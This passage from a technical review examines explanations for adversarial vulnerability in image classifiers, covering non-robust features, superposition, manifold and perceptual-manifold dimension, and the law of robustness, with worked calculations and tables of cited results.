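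Tsipras and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in their model. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and a classifier is 99% accurate. The attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. An attacked input whose strong feature is right then looks the same as an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Unaltered inputs of this kind make up 5% of the data. Since the classifier errs on only 1% of all inputs, it gets at least four fifths of them right, and therefore gets at least four fifths of the matching attacked inputs wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

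Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a different one that is accurate but fragile.

### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, two of which concern the definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the example of a robust feature with an added fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The combination is both useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that a network could not have learned to classify ordinary images from such combinations. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that has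 the same value on all real data and differs only elsewhere.

Another comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), offers a different explanation of the relabelling experiment. An attack that makes a network classify a dog as an aeroplane may also make the picture very slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Blueness is a robust feature, and a network might learn from a faint trace of it. When the target labels are random, nothing else that people can see in the image predicts the label, so even a faint trace helps. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in this version of the experiment.

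Such traces are a much weaker explanation when the target is fixed, because the clearly visible features then point to the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their networks learned the hidden patterns better than the visible ones in this version. But this result depends on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the new network gave the correct label on 23.7% of ordinary test images and the label that matched the visible features on 40.4%.

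Nakkiran also made adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the target network, then looked for changes that made the target give a chosen wrong label while the other ten, on average, still gave the right one. This removes the patterns that the networks share and leaves the quirks of the target. In the relabelling experiment, he pushed every image towards the next class on the list.

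| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Also fools a newly trained network | Correct label after training on the altered images | Next class's label after such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled the target network about 99% of the time, almost as often as PGD. But a network trained on the adversarial examples it produced learned only the patterns that people see. So a network would still have adversarial examples even if every useful non-robust feature were removed from it.

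A second demonstration uses data with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image, because to fit the wrong labels, its predictions had to change sharply between nearly identical images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

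Engstrom and colleagues accept both demonstrations. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the problem, so fixing a network's quirks won't solve all of it. They also think Nakkiran's attack supports their explanation of transfer, because the examples from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks.

Non-robust features may be shortcuts for predicting labels rather than general properties of images. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extracted these features from networks trained on labels and found them of little use for contrastive learning (matching altered versions of the same picture), masked-image modelling (filling in hidden parts) or diffusion models (which learn to remove noise). This is consistent with the relabelling experiment, because the second network there also learned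 from labels. Each of the other methods could still have non-robust features of its own, which an attack on a label-trained network would not reveal.

### Superposition

These explanations all concern patterns in the input, but another concerns how a network stores what it has detected. Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" for a property, such as "is written in French", that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer stores more than m features by using directions that overlap.

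*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a small network trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. If x is the list and W the matrix of weights, the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When features are sparse, meaning that most are zero on any given input, overlapping features rarely interfere with each other. The network can then reduce its overall error by storing more features than it has dimensions, and negative values of b suppress the small errors that remain.

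An attacker can exploit the overlaps between features. Three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart, so that each overlaps the others by −0.5. Before the ReLU, the output for the first feature is then x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. Raising the first value and lowering the other two by half as much moves this output by √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 1.22, times the L2 length of the change. Without overlaps, the factor would be 1. In general, if N features of equal length spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(N/m).

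With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 2.2 for an L2 attack and can reach about 21 for an L∞ attack, which can move all 100 values by the full amount. This resembles the linear argument, but here the number of features per dimension determines how much damage the small changes do.

Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse the features were and attacked each network by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

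### Tests of superposition

Some tests change the amount of superposition and measure robustness, and only these can show that superposition causes vulnerability. Others change robustness and look for signs of superposition, or only compare the two.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and roughly halved their average overlap. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs that the attacker starts from, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect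 rather than created it.

They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that adversarial training may make a network drop its non-robust features. The autoencoder would then have fewer features to reconstruct, even if overlaps had nothing to do with the vulnerability.

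They also found that PGD attacks raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. This increase is consistent with the attacks working through many overlapping features, though a successful attack might activate many features for other reasons.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained less favourable results with another measure. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

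F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is the effective number of features. It is 100 if 100 features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one feature has nearly all of it. Superposition is measured as F divided by the number of neurons. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. F fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, but it as much as doubled on two-class tasks. Very narrow networks lost features, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

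These findings may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is a much harder task for a network of the same design. The findings still show that a network can become more robust while its effective number of features grows. Bereska and colleagues changed the training rather than superposition, and they do not settle whether the connection is causal.

The most direct interventions come from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input lists evidence for several classes, and the true label is the class with the most. They can therefore check whether an attack has changed the true label. A linear network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and computes a score for each class from them. If E is the compression matrix and wₛ and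 wₜ are the directions for the original and target classes, the most damaging L2 change points along

Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. The formula would also hold for a linear network without superposition, so the match alone doesn't show that overlaps cause the weakness. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

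They also varied the number of classes. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five. Adding classes makes a task harder on its own, so the number of classes can't explain why the eight-class task did worse. The cause must be the lack of room in two dimensions. In another test, they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the inputs for that class.

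The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was strongly correlated, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final scores of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They then compared how each attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

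Overlaps shape the attack when there are few dimensions, but adding dimensions didn't make the network robust. Under an L∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The attack success rate therefore rose slightly, from 80% to 85%. Stevinson and colleagues read the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The network also stayed vulnerable after most of the overlap was removed from the last layer. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control, or something else.

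| Test | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, toy networks | Sparsity, and with it superposition | Vulnerability more than tripled |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy networks | Adversarial training | Overlaps roughly halved |
| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | Autoencoders reconstructed activations better |
| Bereska and colleagues, several networks | Adversarial training | Effective features rose or fell, depending on task and width |
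| Stevinson and colleagues, artificial task | Dimensions and number of classes | Attacks failed once the overlaps were gone |
| Stevinson and colleagues, vision transformers | Dimensions of the last layer | Attack pattern changed, but robust accuracy barely did |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tests and concludes that shared directions cause vulnerability in controlled examples. It is still unknown whether shared directions are necessary for vulnerability, or how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

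### Predictions for larger models

| Account | More training data | More width | More features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | Vulnerability remains | No prediction | Smaller changes succeed if each feature carries less evidence |
| Overfitting to wrong labels | Vulnerability falls once the network can't memorise the data | No prediction | No prediction |
| Superposition | Vulnerability can remain even with unlimited data | Vulnerability falls if the number of features stays the same | Vulnerability rises if width stays the same |

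More data should not make an ordinarily trained network abandon non-robust features, because those features predict the label. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, extra examples would let the network weight the weak, non-robust features more accurately. Adversarial training can prevent this, but how much data it needs is a separate question. A wider network can represent more features of both kinds, robust and non-robust, and the theory doesn't determine which it will use.

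Nakkiran's example of black and white squares suggests that cleaner labels and earlier stopping would help. The effect of more data is less clear, because it also adds wrong labels for the network to fit, as long as the network can still memorise every example.

Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition, in which features overlap, can be the best solution even with unlimited data if the features are sparse and the network has too few dimensions. Width should help only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to store more features as well, since autoencoders need more directions to describe them. Nobody knows how the ratio of features to dimensions changes in the largest models, so the theory doesn't yet predict whether they will be more or less robust. The dimension of a perceptual manifold, the set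 of all inputs that a model confidently assigns to one class, can't replace a count of stored features.

Elhage and colleagues predict that mixture-of-experts models should need less superposition, because they run only some of their parts on each input and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. If superposition is a main cause of vulnerability, such a model should be harder to attack than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of whether mixture-of-experts models have less superposition.

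## The dimension of the data and the dimension of what a model accepts

A colour photograph of 320 by 320 pixels has 307,200 values, but photographs of dogs and churches vary in only about 12 to 31 independent ways, depending on the estimation method. Training examples constrain a network along those few directions and leave it almost free in all the others. Real data lie on a thin set called the data manifold, and the manifold account attributes adversarial examples to the directions that lead off it. A newer account, from 2026, focuses on the set of inputs that a network accepts as members of a class. For cats, this set appears to have thousands of dimensions, while the set of actual cat pictures has about twenty.

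### Directions without data

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates the intrinsic dimension of several image sets in three ways. Local principal component analysis (PCA) counts the directions in which an image differs noticeably from its closest neighbours. The other two use the distances to those neighbours.

| Images | Values | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
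|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| Dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Dogs and churches, 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 22 | 30 |
| Dogs and churches, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 |

The highest resolution has 25 times as many values as the lowest, but the estimates barely differ. Measures that fit one flat subspace to the whole data set give higher numbers, because a curved set with few dimensions can bend through many directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 directions capture 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 capture 95%. None of these numbers measures volume, the property that makes the image classes of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues localized.

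In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain that a robust classifier must correctly label every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold is only a curve. A classifier can therefore be perfect on the manifold and wrong in much of the tube.

Adversarial training covers the tube with balls of radius ε around the training examples, and in many dimensions the balls leave most of it uncovered. Take a point on a flat 20-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, at a distance of 0.1ε from the nearest training example. Of all the points that lie within ε of it in directions off the manifold, the example's ball contains a share of

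(1 − 0.1²)^(3,052/2),

or about one in 4.6 million. Nearly all the others lie almost the full ε from the manifold, just outside the ball. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a method which guarantees correct labels only inside the balls can need unrealistic amounts of data, while a classifier that picks the nearest training example needs far less. Their result limits the guarantee, and a trained network may still be right outside the balls.

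The most robust boundary also depends on the norm used to measure changes. Gilmer and colleagues used two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The boundary that best resists L2 changes runs halfway between them, 0.15 from each. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the boundary that best resists L∞ changes comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere in places.

### Why training leaves the weakness in place

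According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), training first pulls the decision boundary close to the data manifold, then forms dimples in the boundary that put each group of examples on the correct side. A short step off the manifold is therefore enough to cross the boundary.

Melamed and her co-authors proved something similar for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that training changes only the hidden neurons' weights. As with the single linear neuron trained on enlarged images, the weights then keep their random starting values in the directions without data. Suppose ℓ of the n directions contain no data and a share q of the hidden neurons is active on some input. The part of the gradient that points off the subspace then has a length of at least

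√(qℓ/2n).

If half the neurons are active and CIFAR-10 fills 216 directions, this value is 0.48. That is large enough for an attacker to exploit when the output is about 1 and the input has a length of about √n.

They also proved that one small change in these directions can alter the labels of many inputs, but the theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · ln(m²n), where m is the number of hidden neurons. With the CIFAR-10 figures, that allows at most eight neurons. For an output of 1, the theorem then guarantees only that a change of length 47 or less is enough, while an input with values of about 1 has a length of just 55. Real images also vary slightly in the other 2,856 directions, so training affects the weights there.

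If leftover starting weights are the cause, the remedy is simple, since Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights makes the network more robust off the subspace. Haldar and colleagues object that this weakness comes from unfinished training, because the leftover weights become negligible if training continues to convergence. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random shift in the directions where its members don't vary. The shifts differ between clusters, so they help predict the label, and a fully trained network relies on them. These shifts are what Ilyas and colleagues call useful non-robust features. Smaller starting weights and a weight penalty helped only slightly in simulations of this model.

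Haldar and colleagues prove that as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, the L2 change needed off the manifold levels off while the L∞ change shrinks towards zero. The gradient argument predicts the same pattern. They tested it in two ways:

- They added a grey border to MNIST digits, which raises the ambient dimension and adds no information. The L2 change needed to fool a network fell and then levelled off.
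- They trained ResNet-18s to tell dogs from churches at the three resolutions in the table. Accuracy was about 99%, but L∞ attacks did more harm at higher resolution.

The border is the same grey in every image, so it cannot contain the cluster shifts described in the theorem. Weights left over from initialization explain that result at least as well.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If the manifold account is right, ordinary attacks should lead away from the data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images whose manifold they knew, because they had generated the images by rotating, stretching and shifting letters from 1,000 fonts. When they attacked a classifier, the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at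 right angles.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any change to these images would leave the manifold nearly at right angles. The images have 784 dimensions, and a random change has only about 11% of its length along a ten-dimensional manifold. The result shows that attacks are not strongly concentrated along the manifold, but not that errors are especially common off it.

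Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold. They used a generator that turns a few hidden numbers into an image, and changed those numbers instead of the pixels. A misclassified image counted as an adversarial example only if its original class was still more probable than any other. (They point out that the attack in the model of Tsipras and colleagues breaks this rule, which weakens that model as evidence that accuracy and robustness must conflict.) On-manifold examples existed but were harder to find, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

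As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with test error. On-manifold examples therefore behave like ordinary test errors. With more data, ordinary attacks still succeeded about as often, unless the researchers also used adversarial training.

Directions in which the data do not vary cannot explain every adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues used data on spheres that have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, and their attack found adversarial examples without leaving the spheres.

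### Measuring what a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shift attention from the data to the perceptual manifold. For a class c and inputs with D values between 0 and 1, they define it as

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class. They set the threshold p₀ at 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. To draw one sample from this set, they follow a procedure much like an attack without a budget:

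1. Start with static, an image in which every value is random and evenly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image a small step along the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class.
3. Reset any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the probability passes the threshold, then stop.

They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio (PR) measures how evenly the samples' variance is spread over independent directions. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

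PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals D if all the variances are the same and 1 if only one of them is above zero.

The two-nearest-neighbours method (2NN) divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a space of d dimensions, half of these ratios are below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0002 for 3,000. The method estimates d from the ratios. It underestimates d unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat high values as lower bounds.

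Strictly speaking, a perceptual manifold has D dimensions for any ordinary network. The network's confidence changes continuously with the input, so a tiny ball of accepted inputs surrounds each accepted input in all D directions. The estimates describe how widely the samples spread, not dimension in the exact sense.

The same holds for people. They still recognize a cat in a picture with faint static over it, and the static can vary in D dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues use ordinary photographs to represent human perception, but these are only a small part of the images a person would accept.

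### The gap between networks and photographs

| Network and images | Values | PR, photographs | PR, perceptual manifold | 2NN, photographs | 2NN, perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,000 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |
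| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

The WideResNet and the ResNet-50 were not adversarially trained, and both have 0% robust accuracy. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", meaning that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not. But a set can extend in thousands of directions and still be so thin that it has little volume. The only volume they report is a rough estimate that treats the perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid.

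CLIP compares images with text and has no fixed list of classes, so its perceptual manifold is defined by a similarity score of at least 0.6 rather than by a probability. Photographs score only about 0.3 on vague descriptions such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. The manifold therefore leaves out typical photographs of cats, even though it extends in almost every direction. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave about the same dimension.

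The dimension was lower in more robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the public ranking RobustBench and found that the PR fell from about 3,000 in the non-robust networks to about 250 in the most robust. The lower bound from 2NN fell to about 150. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

Samples from most of the perceptual manifolds looked like static, but a few were recognizable:

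| Robust accuracy | PR of the classes shown | What the samples looked like |
|---|---|---|
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Static in every class |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognizable animals |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognizable animals |

In the two more robust networks, the recognizable classes were those with the lowest dimension. But the main directions of variation in a robust network's samples matched those in photographs barely better than chance.

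### Distance to an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to vulnerability through distance. If a perceptual manifold fills nearly all the directions of the input space, every image should be close to it. They make this precise with a model in which the perceptual manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions. The centre of the ellipsoid and the starting image are both random points in the cube. The expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is then roughly

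(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate, so every direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. In the ellipsoid's own directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the surface counts.

They drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3, and set D to 3,072:

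- At d = 20, the missing directions contribute 3,052/6, or 509. The second term is zero, because √(20/6) is only 1.8.
- At d = 3,072, no directions are missing, and the second term is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

For the second case, however, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. That figure is correct for their ellipsoid, since an exact calculation of the nearest point gives about 52. The formula's result is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The ellipsoid's radii are unequal, and a random point sticks out much further along the short ones.

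The next table compares these distances with a common attack budget. The last column shows how far each value would have to move if the change were spread evenly.

| Case, D = 3,072 | Squared L2 distance | L2 distance | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid with 20 dimensions | 509 | 22.6 | 104/255 |
| Ellipsoid with 3,072 dimensions, exact | 52 | 7.2 | 33/255 |
| Ellipsoid with 3,072 dimensions, formula | 11 | 3.3 | 15/255 |
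| Largest attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 8/255 |

Raising the dimension from 20 to 3,072 brings the ellipsoid about three times closer in L2 norm, but a typical image is still four times farther away than the attack can reach, so the model does not produce adversarial examples of ordinary size. The ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension. A 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at a squared distance of 468, almost as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

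In real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured how far each search moved from its starting image. The squared distance was about 600 for the perceptual manifolds with the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most. Searches that started from photographs covered slightly shorter distances, and the networks ranked similarly.

These averages are a poor guide to the size of a successful attack. The network with a robust accuracy of 71.1% misclassifies the other 28.9% of test images when they can be changed by a squared distance of at most 3.0. An attacker looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong label, and doesn't need the network to be 90% confident in that label.

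### Cause or symptom

The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy could arise even if dimension had no effect on robustness. If a network is easy to fool for another reason, such as large gradients, a search that starts from static needs only a tiny change to pass the threshold. The finished samples are still almost pure static, which varies equally in every direction, so the measured dimension is high.

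One can calculate what the estimators give for static that no network has altered. With N samples, the participation ratio comes out at about

D / (1 + D/N).

A million samples of random noise give an estimated dimension of 3,063 for inputs with 3,072 values and about 131,000 for inputs with 150,528. The 2NN method gives roughly 470 for the smaller inputs. These estimates are very close to those reported for the non-robust networks, so the estimates for such networks may mostly reflect the noise the search started from.

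In a robust network, the search has to go much further and replaces more of the static with patterns from the network's gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reviews evidence that robust models' gradients tend to match what people see in a class, and that training a model to have such gradients can itself make it more robust. Following these gradients would produce recognizable animals, and pictures of animals vary in fewer ways than static. The lower dimension, the longer distance and the recognizable samples could then all result from the gradients matching what people see.

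Salvatore and colleagues support their own explanation by arguing that if vulnerability came only from non-robust features, a robust network would ignore those features and not compress its whole perceptual manifold. But a network may use thousands of weak features spread over the whole input, and ignoring them all could have much the same effect as compressing the whole manifold.

Three experiments would help to settle the question:

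- Start the search from photographs or plain grey images, and check whether the networks keep their order. Salvatore and colleagues did this for distance but not for dimension.
- Train a network to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds without showing it any adversarial examples, then attack it. If high dimension is the cause, robust accuracy should rise.
- Make networks robust in several unrelated ways, and check whether the dimension always falls.

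*CCAR* (2026) describes a related intervention, a training method that reduces the number of active dimensions in a network's internal features. Networks trained this way withstood random noise better than ordinary ones. However, the dimension of the internal features differs from that of the perceptual manifold, and random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack.

Earlier measurements suggest that a lower dimension is not enough. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, studied the same kind of set by taking a random flat slice of the input space through a training image of another class and searching only within that slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class. Two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so if searches begin to succeed in slices of d* dimensions,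 the perceptual manifold has an effective dimension of about D − d*. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

Averaging the outputs of several networks lowered the dimension. In small ensembles, the gap between the dimension and 3,072 grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues had found that an ensemble of twelve was almost as easy to fool as a single network. Training on randomly shuffled labels also lowered the dimension, but a network that had fitted wrong labels in Nakkiran's experiment became extremely fragile. These comparisons combine results from different networks and data sets, so they count against the causal claim but don't refute it.

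### Predictions for larger models

Under the manifold account, higher resolution makes ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable to L∞ attacks because it adds pixel values much faster than ways for images to vary. More training data should remove errors on the manifold but leave most errors off it. Melamed's bound on the gradient depends on the share of neurons that are active, not the number of neurons, so width alone does not change the bound. Adversarial training could remove the weakness because its perturbed examples extend in every direction, but Haldar and colleagues expect it to need many more examples for the same reason.

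The perceptual-manifold account predicts that a larger model will become robust only if the dimension of its perceptual manifolds falls towards that of natural images. Ordinary scaling seems to raise their dimension instead, since Fort and colleagues found that it rose with both network width and the number of training images. If high dimension causes vulnerability, wider networks trained on more data should be easier to attack.

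But in the same study, networks with higher dimension were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. The 2026 paper, which shares two authors with this study, found the reverse. The two papers tested different kinds of robustness, and the later one used networks from a ranking for resistance to attacks, so both correlations may be real. If they are, we can't predict from dimension alone whether a larger model will be more robust.

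Broader training did not lower the dimension of the perceptual manifolds in the one case tested. CLIP learned from text and from a far wider range of pictures than ImageNet contains, but its manifolds extend in nearly as many directions as the input has values, as do those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

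## How many parameters and how much data robustness requires

The theories so far predict whether larger models will be more or less vulnerable, but not how large a model must be to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proposed an answer in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Their theorem, the law of robustness, implies that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of input dimensions, while fitting it at all takes only about as many parameters as examples.

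Papers on this law write n for the number of training examples, d for the input dimension (written n in the earlier formulas) and p for the number of parameters.

### The law and its assumptions

The law concerns a model f that outputs a number and learns from labels between −1 and 1. It has three assumptions:

- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the model's output only slightly.
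- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that each do. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the share of inputs on which its value differs from its average by t or more is then at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution.
- The labels contain noise, a part with variance σ² that nobody could predict from the input.

Suppose the model's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by a margin τ, so that it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

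(τ/σ) · √(nd/p).

Inputs in this theory usually have length about 1, so a robust model needs a Lipschitz constant that stays small as n and d grow. That requires p to be about nd.

### Why smooth functions rarely fit random labels

A function with a Lipschitz constant of 2, chosen without seeing the data, has almost no chance of fitting 50,000 random points on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions if each point is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The function's average over the sphere is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry with c = 1, the function reaches that label on at most 2 · exp(−3,072/8), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁶, of the sphere. About 25,000 of the points have that label, so the probability that the function fits them all is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 4.1 million.

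A network can represent many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, a network with p parameters has 2¹⁶ᵖ possible settings. The chance that at least one setting fits is at most the number of settings times the chance that a given one fits, so a fit is extremely unlikely unless p is at least about 860,000. The number of parameters needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the Lipschitz constant, so if the constant is allowed to be as large as 10, about 33,000 could be enough.

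In general, each function fits with probability about exp(−nd/L²), and the logarithm of the number of functions is about p. A fit is plausible only if p is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p). The full proof replaces the coin tosses with partly noisy labels. If a model's training error is below σ², its outputs must correlate with the noise, and the same counting argument shows how unlikely this is for a smooth function.

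The counting argument fails if parameters can be arbitrarily large, because a single parameter could then select any function from an enormous list. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that breaks the law this way. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that, up to a logarithmic factor, the law still holds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs or other piecewise-linear units. Each unit puts a kink in the function, and kinks in different places can't cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the size of every kink.

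About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. One such function has a bump around each training point, with height equal to the point's label, that falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on the sphere are farther apart than that, so the bumps fit every label without interfering. The function needs only the points and their labels, which are n(d + 1) numbers.

The law gives a rate of growth but not a usable threshold. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version in which the Lipschitz constant is at least (τ/512) · √(nd/p), leaving out c and a logarithmic factor. For CIFAR-10, where nd is about 154 million, this formula guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for networks with fewer than about 590 parameters, even if the labels are purely random. Peter doesn't claim that the constant in the formula is the best possible, and the coin-toss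 calculation gives a much stronger result.

### What it predicts for real data sets

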